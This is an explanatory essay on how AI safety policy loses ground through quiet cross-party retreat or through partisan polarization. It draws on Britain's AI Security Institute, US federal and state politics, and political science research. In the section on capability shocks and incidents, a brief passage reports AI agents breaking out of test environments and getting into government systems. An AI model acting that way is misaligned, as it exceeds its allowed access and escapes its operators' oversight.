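# Retreat by consensus and partisan polarization as risks to durable AI safety policy

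## What it means for AI safety policy to lose ground and to recover

AI safety policy is government policy on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. The main fears are that criminals or hostile states will use AI for cyberattacks or weapons, that it will manipulate people on a large scale, and that its operators will lose control of it. Most of the policy concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In November 2023, Britain set up the first state body devoted to AI safety and hosted the first international summit on the subject. OpenAI was then openly asking governments to license powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of American and foreign AI rules. About two years later, the summits had dropped "safety" from their title, and the US federal government was working to block state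 frontier AI laws.

AI safety policy can lose ground either because all the main parties quietly drop it or because they divide over it, with one side defending it and the other attacking it. Both leave the state with less safety policy than before, but they may differ a good deal in what happens when an accident or an alarming new model makes governments want their safety institutions back.

### The parts of a safety institution

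A safety institution is a law, agency, budget, team or access agreement through which a state examines or limits risks from advanced AI. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has most of what such an institution could want. It is part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. By its own account, it has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority use of public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion.

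The same list of resources includes access to leading models before their release. Parliament approves the money and the government hires the staff, but private companies own the models, and AISI sees them early only because those companies agree to it.

That arrangement dates from the institute's founding. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers gave the new body three jobs: to test advanced AI systems, to do basic safety research, and to help companies, governments and researchers share information voluntarily. They also said that AISI would not be a regulator, would not certify any system as safe, and would not be responsible for decisions to release one. Its staff still see their role this way. In the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), a plan for working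 with developers on common standards, they wrote that they do not seek to mandate anything.

If AISI finds a dangerous flaw, it can tell the company and ministers, but the company decides what to do. If a company declines to hand over its next model, AISI has no legal power to compel it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that only legislation could change this.

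When an MP pressed a British minister in May 2026 about the reliance on voluntary commitments, the minister answered that a series of regulations already applies to AI systems "at the point of use", according to Westminster Brief's copy of the parliamentary record. Such regulations cover businesses that deploy a model, but they do much less to govern the developer that trains it and decides when to release it. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs from three parties identified ten gaps in the law for developers, including the lack of any power to obtain a model, require incident reports, or stop a release.

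Safety policy also includes draft law that somebody keeps ready, which is easy to overlook because it has no office or budget line. A bill with settled definitions and known opponents can save a government months of work. CSIS treats the frontier AI laws of American states as a possible blueprint for a federal statute. Campaigners also write drafts, and the group ControlAI has a plan to turn AISI into an independent regulator that can enforce safety standards.

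A change of name does not by itself mean that a policy has lost ground. It is often the first visible sign that a government's interest has cooled, but it reveals much less about capacity than about politics. The association that links AISI to its counterparts, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It still has ten members, and the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) records that it finished its first joint guidance on testing after the change. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also lost "safety" from its name in 2025, and the following year it signed testing agreements with three more companies. Judging how much ground a policy has lost therefore requires examining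 each of its parts separately.

### Two patterns of retreat

Retreat by consensus happens when the main parties all lower the priority of AI safety, through delay, silence or renaming, and none makes an issue of it. For example, a government postpones a bill it had promised, the opposition does not ask about it, and there is no vote for voters or journalists to follow.

Polarization happens when parties take opposed positions on AI safety and their supporters adopt those positions. One party passes safety rules and the other campaigns against them, so the rules expand or shrink with each election, but one side always has a reason to defend them.

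Retreat by consensus and partisan polarization are ideal types in the sociologist Max Weber's sense, simplified models of a process with which messier real cases can be compared. The United States is a mixed case. At the federal level, one party appears to have turned against the other's project. Vice President JD Vance told other leaders at a Paris summit in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and the federal standards agency told its partner scientists to remove "AI safety" from the list of skills it expected of them. But the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* counted nine state bills on transparency for AI developers, four proposed by Democrats, four by Republicans, and one by members of both parties. Party leaders in a capital can divide over an issue that legislators elsewhere still treat as ordinary business.

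Countries also move between retreat by consensus and polarization. Parties stay silent on AI safety only as long as none of them thinks it can win votes by raising the issue, and the party that raises it may provoke the other into opposition. A polarized country can move to consensus if a party that has defended safety rules through two lost elections decides that defending them loses votes and stops mentioning them, which leaves both parties agreed on doing nothing.

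Cross-party support for safety is a third condition, and at first it looks much like retreat by consensus. In both cases the parties do not quarrel, and the issue may have low salience, meaning that voters, the press and politicians pay it little attention. Lift inspections, for example, continue even though few people argue about them. When the parties agree to support a policy, its budget arrives each year, the agency gets the powers it asks for and the promised bill is introduced. In retreat by consensus, the promises remain in official documents but are not acted on.

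### Durability and recoverability

Durability is how long a policy stays in force and keeps working through changes of government. Recoverability is how quickly and fully a state can restore or strengthen a weakened safety institution. One can easily exist without the other, as an episode from the autumn of 2026 shows.

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. An official said this was because they are American companies, in a remark that *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) relayed from Politico. By then Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. The White House then reversed its position, and by 11 October, 17 days after the request became public, developers were free to share models with AISI again,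 according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

AISI's arrangement was not very durable, since one request from a foreign government was enough to interrupt the work on which its reputation rests. But it was fairly easy to recover, because AISI had lost only access to the models. It still had its testers, and access could resume without a new law. A statute tends to be more durable but harder to recover, because repealing it and bringing it back both take votes and time.

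How recoverable an institution is depends on the answers to five questions.

1. What capacity survived? An agency on half its budget can grow again from the people who stayed. A government that has disbanded a team must hire a new one against companies that pay more, which is why Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the technical staff AISI's most critical asset. Software survives best of all. AISI gives away Inspect, its framework for testing models, and several other national institutes use it, so the tool would outlive the closure of the agency that built it.

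2. What legal power exists? If a law already in force lets an agency demand a model or halt a release, recovery may take no more than a minister's instruction to use it. If there is no such law, then somebody has to pass one, and the remaining questions become much harder.

3. Who is pressing for action? The important figure is a champion: a party, or an organized group within one, that keeps pressing for a policy and has proposals ready. Campaign groups can do the drafting, but only legislators can bring a bill to a vote. This question separates the two patterns most sharply, since polarization normally leaves a champion in place and retreat by consensus normally does not.

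4. How many veto points must agree? A veto point is a person or body whose agreement is needed before a law can pass. A British government with a secure majority in the House of Commons faces few. A federal law in the United States ordinarily needs the House, the Senate and the president. Veto points cut both ways, because those that slow a repeal also slow a repair.

5. How long does action take? The clock should run from the decision to act until the institution works, which includes drafting, voting, hiring and the date on which the rules take effect. Speed can cost strength.

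California has partly recovered a failed AI safety proposal. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed S.B. 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers, among other things, to be able to shut their models down. In September 2025 Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, S.B. 53, which chiefly requires large developers to write and publish a plan for managing severe risks. This took a year even though Wiener had a text to work from and Newsom had already said what he would refuse. The new law left out the shutdown duty. A requirement to hire outside evaluators was added to the bill in July but, CSIS reports, was removed before the final version. S.B. 1047 had never been law, so California had only a proposal to recover. A state that also had to rebuild an agency would presumably have needed longer.

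### Why months matter

In most fields of policy, such as pensions, a government that neglects its rules for a year can usually correct them later and recover most of the loss. With frontier AI, much of the loss is permanent because of open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download and run a copy, and nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

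On cyber tasks, the AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models perform about as well as the closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. In the twelve months between California's veto and its new law, open models had therefore probably caught up with the best hacking abilities of the previous autumn. The lag may be longer for other kinds of danger. Whatever the exact lag, a testing agency that loses access for a year can resume its work on the next model, but it has lost the chance to test the earlier ones before the public had them, or before freely available copies of the same abilities had spread.

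Changes in the technology also change what a full recovery would mean. Political scientists call it drift when a policy loses its effect because circumstances change and its rules do not. The AI Security Institute (AISI) grew up around testing models shortly before release. In its October 2026 plan, it warned that risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building and using the models internally. A country that lost its pre-release testing in 2025 and restored every part of it in 2027 would therefore still be behind the risks. It is fairer to measure recovery against the present risk than against the institution's former size, which is only a rough guide.

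### Capability shocks and incidents

Two kinds of event can bring a neglected safety policy back to attention. A capability shock is a sudden, visible jump in what AI can do, whether or not anyone is harmed. An incident occurs when an AI system causes harm or acts beyond what its operators intended.

The restricted release of Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026 was a capability shock. Mythos could find thousands of software vulnerabilities in the major operating systems without human help, and the news led the Trump administration to consider government review of models before release for the first time. The order it issued in June made the review voluntary. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee gave examples of incidents as reasons for the public's loss of trust. In these cases, AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of test environments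 and got into government systems.

Incidents and capability shocks affect politics differently because they supply different evidence. After an incident there is usually a date, an injured party and a company that has to explain itself, and investigators can ask which rule would have prevented it. After a capability shock, people who want action have to argue from a forecast of what a model could do in the wrong hands, and their opponents can reply that nothing has happened so far. But a shock may come early enough to prevent harm, whereas an incident by definition has already harmed someone. Either one can open a policy window, a short period in which a problem has attention and a new law or agency becomes possible.

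## How all parties come to drop a safety policy quietly

Retreat by consensus can happen without any agreement between the parties, as long as each separately concludes that AI safety deserves less of its time than something else. The reasons are mostly ordinary, and political scientists identified them in earlier work on pensions, welfare benefits and environmental law, though some do not fully apply to AI safety.

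### Who would notice the loss

A company that wants to build a data center knows what a new rule would cost it and employs lobbyists to tell ministers. The builders, the landowner and the town that expects the jobs have similar reasons to speak up. Safety policy protects everybody a little, mostly against events that have not happened and may not happen until the minister has left office. A bank's customers will never know that it stayed online in 2029 because a tester found a flaw in 2026.

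Political scientists have long held that people organize only when they have a lot at stake. *The New Politics of the Welfare State* (Pierson 1996) used this to explain why welfare programs survived the conservative governments of the 1980s. A pension cut immediately takes money from identifiable people, and voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Pensioners were also well organized. By the late 1980s, the American Association of Retired Persons had 28 million members and 1,300 staff.

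Pierson's argument for expecting pensions to last is also a reason to expect AI safety policy to be fragile. Nobody draws a monthly payment from a testing agency, so a government that neglects one has no lobby of recipients to fear, and most organized interests favor growth.

Industry sometimes supports regulation, but its support can be brief. The AI Now Institute, an American advocacy group that is very critical of large technology companies, points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress in 2023 that regulation was essential. Within fifteen months, OpenAI was lobbying against S.B. 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom later vetoed. Eight Democratic members of Congress also wrote to Newsom that the bill could hurt the state's "innovation economy". Their objection to a bill from their own party suggests that the case for growth appeals across party lines.

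### Retreating without a vote

Weaver (1986) argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* that politicians want to avoid blame more than to win credit, because voters feel losses more keenly than gains. They therefore keep awkward subjects off the agenda, pass decisions to someone else, find a scapegoat, or join whichever side is winning. Pierson added that politicians who want cuts try to make the effects hard to detect or hard to trace to any one person. Where they can, they also seek broad agreement, which spreads the blame. If every party has let a safety bill lapse, none can easily accuse the others.

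*Policy instruments and welfare state reform* (2018) explains that voters can punish a cut only if they can trace a harm in their lives to a particular decision and then to a politician. This is hard in AI safety because, even after a serious incident, someone would have to show that a test that was never run would have caught the fault.

*Dismantling Public Policy* (2012), edited by Bauer, Jordan, Green-Pedersen and Héritier, gives the standard account of how governments shrink a policy. It distinguishes four strategies by whether politicians have decided to dismantle the policy and whether they want people to notice. Gravey and Jordan (2020) set out these strategies in *Policy dismantling at EU level*.

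In dismantling by default, politicians leave the rules alone while circumstances change, so protection falls without anyone taking a decision or attracting attention. A government does this if it keeps its AI testers on the same voluntary terms while developers start using powerful models internally, months before release. Britain's repeatedly deferred AI bill is another example.

In arena shifting, politicians quietly decide to move a policy to another level of government or another body, perhaps with a different budget. Ministers can hand responsibility for frontier AI to existing regulators, a standards committee, or the companies and their voluntary commitments. Any of these may be sensible, but a medicines regulator that can reject a diagnostic tool usually has no power over the developer of the model inside it.

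In symbolic dismantling, politicians publicly announce cuts but deliberately do not carry them out, so little changes. Relabeling is a common sign, and the British and American institutes fit this pattern because they were renamed but still test models. Consensus retreat also produces the reverse, where ministers keep promising a safety law that nobody writes. This can look like symbolic action, but its effect is dismantling by default.

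Active dismantling means cutting a policy openly and seeking credit for it, as President Trump did when he revoked President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. It is rare in a retreat by consensus because it gives opponents a specific decision to attack.

Governments can also weaken a law after passing it. In *Many faces of dismantling*, Pollex and Lenschow (2019) looked for changes in EU environmental policy in non-legislative acts, the follow-up measures that officials adopt once a law is in force. The AI Now Institute described similar pressure on the EU's digital rules in 2025, when critics wanted implementation flexible enough to weaken the rules without changing their text.

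Open attempts to weaken policy have a poor record, at least in the EU. Gravey and Jordan followed attempts to cut EU environmental law from 1992 to 2016, using official documents and 17 interviews. In 1992 the British government listed 37 existing EU directives and regulations that it wanted repealed or weakened. The European Commission offered to drop some proposals for new laws and made vague promises to update the old ones. Over nearly 25 years, the EU dismantled very little of its environmental law. The early attempts were largely symbolic, and the later ones could not gather enough support to pass. The EU has unusually many veto points, so the result may not apply elsewhere. Still, a politician who wanted less safety policy could reasonably conclude that it is best to avoid a vote.

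### Why the opposition does not object

It is normally the opposition's job to expose a safety policy being dropped quietly. Whether it does so depends on issue competition, the contest over which subjects an election will be about. Green-Pedersen (2007), in *The Growing Importance of Issue Competition*, used party manifestos to show that this contest had become a larger part of politics in Western Europe. Each party tries to draw attention to subjects on which it expects to win votes and ignores the others.

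A party usually expects to win votes on the issues it owns, those that voters trust it to handle better than its rivals. In *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections, with a 1980 Case-Study*, Petrocik (1996) compared news reports, what voters named as the country's main problems, and votes in American presidential elections from 1960 to 1992. Candidates stressed different problems, and the problems that worried voters affected how they voted, even after he controlled for the standard predictors of the vote.

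Voters don't associate AI safety with any one party. An opposition leader who spends a parliamentary question on it has one fewer for hospital waiting lists or the price of food, and invites the reply that the opposition would drive investment abroad. An opposition that expects to govern soon would also be setting a standard that it would have to meet itself. According to the ECPR, a European association of political scientists, Green-Pedersen later added that large parties that want office as well as votes also think about possible coalition partners, and may drop a subject that would divide them.

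This theory can overstate how likely parties are to stay silent. In *Parties and Issue Competition*, Green-Pedersen noted that studies repeatedly find parties talking about their rivals' favorite issues as well as their own. Once one party has made a subject prominent, the others may have to discuss it too.

### What parties have said about AI in 33 parliaments

The broadest evidence on what parties say about AI concerns jobs. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) draws on 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. A keyword search in many languages found 19,411 that might concern AI. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was not told the speaker's party, then identified 5,317 that connected AI with work and recorded whether each speaker described a threat or an opportunity and what the speaker wanted done. The model agreed with a human coder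 on whether a speech was about AI and work in 97.8% of the 538 speeches that both coded.

Enabling AI and investing in it made up 55.2% of the responses that speakers proposed, regulation and restriction 21.8%, training 20.6%, and compensation for workers who lose out only 2.3%. The shares of speeches that mentioned threat and opportunity differed by party family as follows. A speech could mention both, so the shares can add up to more than 100%.

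| Party family | AI as a threat to work | AI as an opportunity | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical left | About 90% of speeches | Under a third | Regulation and restriction |
| Greens | More often than opportunity | Less often than threat | Split evenly between regulation and enabling AI |
| Social democrats | About as often as opportunity | About as often as threat | Enabling AI |
| Liberals, conservatives, Christian democrats and radical right | About a third | 80–86% | Enabling AI |

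Most of the parties that usually form governments therefore favor enabling AI. The party families also differed little in how often they raised AI, so none stood out as owning the issue. Parliaments still discuss AI relatively little. The keyword search matched 1.06% of speeches in 2023 and 1.70% in early 2026, and the share on AI and work stayed well below 1%.

Chueri and Törnberg found that opposition parties were somewhat more likely than governing parties to describe AI as a threat and to ask for regulation, after allowing for party family, country and year. The comparison cannot show that losing office changes a party's views, but some opposition parties evidently see something to gain from raising the subject.

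These figures concern work, not catastrophic risk. The largest part of what the study counts as regulation, 36.1%, was about copyright and protection for the media and creative industries. A party may want strict limits on the surveillance of warehouse workers and have no opinion on whether a model can help someone build a weapon. The figures are therefore weaker evidence about frontier safety than about how parties approach AI in general. They also measure speeches, which governments can make without passing any laws.

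### What journalists report when officials agree

The press may not bring a neglected policy to the public's attention. The political scientist W. Lance Bennett argued that because journalists get most of their daily news from officials, the range of opinion in their stories tends to match the range inside government. He called this the indexing hypothesis and tested it in *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States* (1990), using four years of *New York Times* coverage of American funding for the contras, the rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The coverage followed the debate among officials and had little to do with public opinion.

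Later work supports part of this. The economics blog post *U.S. press coverage of foreign crises* (Marginal Revolution, 2011) describes a 1991 paper by Zaller and Chiu, who also found that the American press took its positions from the range of views within government. But when a foreign conflict went well or badly, the press changed its tone more than officials did, so events can push coverage further than the official debate would. The post also mentions a 2008 paper that attributed more independent influence to the media.

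These studies are old, American and about foreign policy, where the government often controls most of the information. Reporters covering AI can call company engineers, academics and former employees, and AI already gets plenty of coverage. Bennett's hypothesis is more convincing as an account of why delayed bills get little coverage. Reporters can write about a model's launch or the size of an investment, but a bill that ministers have not introduced gives them nothing to cover on any particular day. If no politician complains about the delay, an editor has little reason to run the story.

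### What is lost in the meantime

The result is drift, which *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (Hacker 2004) argues is often deliberate. People who oppose a policy do not need to repeal it if they can stop anyone from updating it. The paper's clearest example is a clause in a 1974 American law on employee benefits, which exempted from state regulation any health plan that an employer financed directly. Hardly anyone noticed the clause at the time. Companies rushed to set up such plans, and then they only had to keep Congress from revising the clause, which was fairly easy. The clause hindered states as they tried to help the growing number of people without insurance, an effect that a count of repeals and budget cuts would have missed.

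A neglected body can also undergo conversion, in which the same organization ends up serving a different purpose. Hacker thought this more likely where officials have wide discretion and the policy has few defenders, and expected drift mainly where a policy has tight rules and the legislature is hard to move. The AI safety institutes fit the conditions for conversion better. No statute fixes what AISI must test, so ministers could redirect it to crime, defense or the promotion of British companies without asking Parliament. Conversion is probably the greater risk for agencies without a law behind them, and drift for AI laws.

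Governments also lose staff and usable draft laws, usually without anyone deciding to. A good model tester can earn more at one of the companies whose models they test, and has less reason to stay in government if ministers ignore the findings. A draft law becomes outdated because its definitions describe the models that existed when it was written. The officials who remember the reasons for its wording also move to other jobs. It is hard to say how fast this happens in AI safety, but a government that returns to the subject after three years may have nobody left who can explain the draft.

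### Whether quiet protects an institution

Some of this may be too pessimistic, because an institution has no enemies when nobody is fighting over it. AISI kept its funding and its testers while party leaders said little about AI safety, and its American counterpart gained testing agreements after its name changed. Public fights, however, have done damage. According to the AI Now Institute, the battle over S.B. 1047 encouraged politicians to treat regulation and innovation as opposed, and Republicans went on to target groups that wanted similar laws. In April 2025, Senator Ted Cruz announced an investigation of an AI nonprofit. An official who saw this might well decide to keep testing models and avoid publicity.

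But an obscure institution usually has no supporters either. Hacker found that policies last longer when they create large organizations that were expensive to set up, benefit sizable organized groups, and involve long commitments around which people plan their lives. Social Security, the American public pension, has all these features, and older people defend it. Cash assistance for poor families had weak and scattered supporters, who could not stop Congress from overhauling it in 1996. A small testing agency looks more like cash assistance, so it is safe only until someone wants its money or finds its results inconvenient.

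EU environmental law shows that a policy can last without being obscure. Governments attacked it by name for decades, but it survived because it was law and its opponents lacked the votes to change it. Keeping a policy quiet seems a reasonable way to preserve its staff and software for a few years, but a bad way to obtain legal powers, since somebody has to ask for those in public.

### Where the silence breaks

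Party leaders choose what their party campaigns on, but they do not control everyone in Parliament. Select committees, the cross-party groups of MPs that scrutinize British government departments, can for example revive a subject that party leaders have dropped. Committee members earn a reputation by finding faults, and a report that several parties sign gives none of them an advantage over the others. The British report on gaps in the law for AI developers was a cross-party committee report of this kind.

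In an older example, the British government tried to cut EU environmental law in 1992, and one of the early objections came from Ken Collins, the British chair of the European Parliament's environment committee. Collins feared that the government would dismantle the whole body of environmental law by invoking subsidiarity, the principle that the EU should act only where its member states cannot do so well enough themselves. The Parliament's president later voiced the same concern. If Bennett is right about the press, such objections also matter to reporters because they put an official on record as disagreeing.

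Backbenchers, legislators with no post in the government or party leadership, can ask questions and introduce bills. In the United States, for example, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill in 2026 to halt construction of new AI data centers. Such bills seldom pass, but they put a text on record that others can improve.

In some countries, second chambers are even freer. Members of Britain's House of Lords are not elected by the public, so they can spend weeks on a subject that doesn't win elections, and they can propose amendments on AI to government bills on other subjects. Australia elects its Senate by proportional representation, which gives small parties seats and sometimes the deciding votes.

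An issue that the large parties have abandoned may be an opportunity for a small one. The study *Going green* argues that whether a party responds to green parties on the environment or ignores them depends on how many votes the greens threaten to take from it, and on whether political and economic conditions favor the issue. The radical left and the greens are already the most critical of AI in the workplace. Nobody knows yet whether a small party campaigning on catastrophic risk could take enough votes from a large one to make it respond.

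Campaign groups such as ControlAI need to find a legislator who will take up one of their proposals. If that legislator belongs to a small party that is winning votes, the large parties have to either adopt the proposal or campaign against it.

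## How a safety policy becomes a partisan dispute

Most quarrels between parties fade after an election or two, but a few change what the parties stand for. In *Issue Evolution* (1989), Edward Carmines and James Stimson used race in American politics to explain how this happens. In the 1950s, Republicans in Congress were if anything slightly more liberal on civil rights than Democrats, many of whom were southern segregationists. The 1958 elections then brought liberal northern Democrats into the Senate, and in 1964 the Republicans nominated Barry Goldwater, who had voted against the Civil Rights Act. Politicians moved first, party activists followed, and ordinary voters changed last, once they could see where each party stood.

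AI safety could become partisan in the same way. At first, no party is identified with the issue. Then a prominent politician sponsors a policy, which ties it to a party, and leaders of the other party come out against it. Voters take cues from the leaders they already trust. Finally, donors and activists make it politically risky to compromise.

The process can stop at any point, and Carmines and Stimson thought it usually does. An issue is more likely to divide the whole public if it is "easy", meaning that people can react to it without technical knowledge. Easy issues include whether a chatbot may discuss suicide with a child and whether a data center may push up a town's electricity bills, while whether a developer must report the results of its tests for dangerous capabilities is a hard issue. Frontier safety is therefore probably more likely to become partisan by being linked to easy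 issues than on its own.

### How state legislators lost their early agreement

The closest study of this process in AI policy is Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff's *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026). In December 2021 they emailed a survey to 7,355 American state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states answered. They also used votes, hearings and floor debates to study four cases of AI regulation that passed in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado between 2019 and 2022.

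About 65% of the legislators thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. About 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans considered the social and ethical risks a major concern. Jacobson and colleagues identified four triggers that could turn this agreement into a party dispute: how politicians define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who takes part in the debate, and which policy subsystem the issue falls under. A policy subsystem is the established circle of committees, officials and lobbies that deals with a field such as policing or insurance.

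A 2019 Idaho bill shows how much the definition of the problem matters. It covered software that helps courts decide whether to release defendants before trial. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased, and opponents disputed that it was. The Republican sponsor then argued for transparency instead, and dropped a requirement to show that the software was free of bias. The Republican-dominated legislature passed the bill unanimously.

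In Illinois, whether a rule on AI in hiring divided the parties depended on the policy tool it used. A 2019 law that made employers tell applicants when AI would analyze their video interviews had support from both parties. Two years later, an amendment required some employers to report the race of applicants and hires, and a small bloc of Republicans voted against it, although it contained no means of enforcement. The same divide appeared in the survey, where 67% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans chose formal government regulation. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less likely to support more government capacity and expertise in AI. A public testing agency would add that kind of capacity, so Republicans may be less willing to support it than a disclosure rule.

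Colorado's two cases differed in who testified. At hearings on insurers' use of AI in 2021, ten insurance associations opposed the bill or asked for radical changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified, and the vote followed party lines. A year later, six academics supported limits on facial recognition, and only two witnesses, both from the security industry, opposed them. Some Republicans voted for that bill, including vocal opponents of the insurance bill.

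The facial recognition bill covered schools as well as the police, which kept it from becoming another argument about crime. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping," which means looking for the policy field where a new issue will meet the least resistance. Idaho's sponsor similarly presented his bill as a question of how government uses AI rather than as criminal justice reform.

They say agreement narrowed later because AI became linked to issues already associated with one party or the other, developers organized their lobbying better, and legislators moved from simple disclosure to stronger duties. Some of the early agreement may also have been illusory. A Republican could vote for a notice requirement to head off stricter rules, while a Democrat could vote for it as a first step toward them.

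Only about 2% of the legislators replied, and the four cases leave out every bill that failed. None of the bills concerned catastrophic risk, where agreement has lasted longer than one might expect from the study. In 2026 the Illinois legislature passed a frontier AI bill almost unanimously despite a threat from President Trump, according to Fortune (2026). The bill requires an independent auditor to check whether developers follow their own safety policies, a stronger tool than the reporting rule that had divided the same legislature in 2021. It addressed biological weapons, power failures and large-scale hacking, fears not tied to either party. How politicians define the problem may therefore matter more than how strict the rule is.

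### Leaders move first, and voters may follow

In October 2024, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published *The Need for AI Safety Has Bipartisan Consensus at the Highest Ranks*. Its evidence was a speech by President Biden and social media posts by Ivanka Trump, Donald Trump's daughter. This supposed consensus depended on Republican leaders not having taken a position yet. Trump's revocation of Biden's order on AI and Vance's speech in Paris ended it within five months.

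It is hard to tell from an ordinary poll whether voters follow such signals, since a person may support a party because of its policies. In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), the political scientist Gabriel Lenz addressed this problem by using surveys that repeatedly interviewed the same people. During the 2000 presidential campaign, for example, George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest some of their Social Security taxes in the stock market. Voters who learned the candidates' positions tended to adopt the view of the candidate they already preferred, and few switched candidates to match their own view of the policy.

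American opinion on AI has moved in a way that fits Lenz's account. *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2024, updated in 2026) describes a survey that has asked 11 new people every day since April 2024 whether they support further development of AI. By the end of May 2026, it had 8,551 respondents. Average support fell from 0.99 to 0.46 on a scale from −3 to +3, at different rates in the two parties. Republican support has been above Democratic support since December 2024, the month after Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress. Jacobson and colleagues note that a survey published in 2019 had found Democrats more supportive. Jones suggests that people may support a powerful new technology more when their own party holds power. But each person answers only once, so the survey can't show whether individuals changed their minds, and its question is about developing AI, not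 regulating it.

Some of the division may come from voters. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* (Borwein, Magistro and colleagues) surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians on who would gain and who would lose from the technology. Dolan (2026) reports that their answers fell into four groups, which closely matched existing political preferences. People who saw AI as a threat wanted to slow or prevent job losses, while optimists preferred to help workers adapt. A politician campaigning on either view would therefore already have an audience. A survey of Germans and Americans, *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), also found that Green and Democratic supporters were the most likely to want AI systems' output moderated. The paper suggests that signals from party leaders help explain this, but people who already wanted moderation may prefer those parties.

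American voters are still less divided over AI than over most issues. In a 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought that Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump. That gap of 65 points was the smallest of any issue in the survey; on immigration, inflation and the economy it was 75 or 76 points. Some Republican voters also disagree with Trump about preemption, a federal ban on state AI laws. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump voters in red states oppose AI accelerationism* found Trump voters in Republican states less likely to support candidates who favor preemption. The institute itself opposes preemption, which may have influenced its choice of questions.

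### What party labels do in experiments

The cleanest test would be to show everyone the same AI safety rule, but tell some people that Democrats proposed it and others that Republicans did. Published experiments like this on AI rules are hard to find, so the evidence comes from related subjects.

In a June 2024 experiment with 4,451 Americans, Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke told some participants that Democrats had used AI to deceive voters, told others that Republicans had, and told a third group nothing (*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, 2024). The accused party's ratings did not fall significantly among its supporters or even its opponents. Across their experiments, however, deceptive uses increased support for stricter AI regulation, including a complete ban on developing AI. People seem to have blamed the technology more than the party. The experiment took place before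 Trump's return to office, and the results might be different now.

Party labels had more effect in two experiments on a hypothetical American trade agreement. Ma and Miles (2025) found that people supported the agreement significantly less when they learned that their own party opposed it or that the other party supported it. If people respond to AI rules the same way, a bill could lose support among Republican voters when a Democrat sponsors it, even if its text stays the same.

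Experiments may exaggerate this, because they often give people a party's position and little else. Skytte (2025), in *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues*, used real news coverage, which usually contains more detail about the policy, and found that most people barely changed their views. Tappin and McKay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, tested two possible remedies. According to a summary by the NOMIS Foundation, clear information about a policy made people less likely to follow their party, but encouraging them to think harder had no measurable effect.

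For AI safety this is only partly reassuring, since most people know little about the subject. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, in which only 24% of the control group knew that chatbots such as ChatGPT work by prediction. The party of a safety bill's sponsor may not matter much if the news explains what the bill would do, but voters have little else to go on when the coverage is mostly about political conflict.

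### Donors and activists raise the price of compromise

Politicians can often ignore voters with mild opinions, but not people who pay for campaigns or vote in primaries. In November 2025 Leading the Future, a political fund with $100 million to spend on promoting AI, chose its first target, Alex Bores, a Democratic candidate for Congress who had sponsored New York's frontier AI bill. Weigel (2025) wrote in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that the attack boosted his campaign. Such spending might still convince less combative legislators in both parties that it is safer to leave AI alone.

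Activists press party leaders to take sides. When the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, avoided taking a position on preemption, the progressive group Demand Progress published a poll to push him. *As Democratic Leader Jeffries Keeps Quiet* reported that 70% of Democratic voters wanted their leaders to oppose preemption and 15% wanted them to support it.

The obvious federal compromise is to trade national safety rules for limits on state laws. A Republican and a Democrat introduced a bill along these lines in 2026, according to NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*. A Democrat who votes for it risks being attacked for surrendering to the technology companies, and a Republican risks being attacked for regulating them, so either may vote against it despite agreeing with most of the text.

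### Whether a quarrel keeps safety alive

Polarization might still be better than silence. A party that has publicly defended a safety law has reasons to return to it. Its staff keep the drafts up to date, it can hire experts who leave the agency, and its activists can hold it to its promises when it regains power. In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, an essay on advocates' strategy from shortly after the Paris summit, Leicht argues that a cause in a major party's platform will eventually get its turn because majorities change. He adds that the other side usually struggles to repeal as much as its rivals passed, unless the subject has become extraordinarily political.

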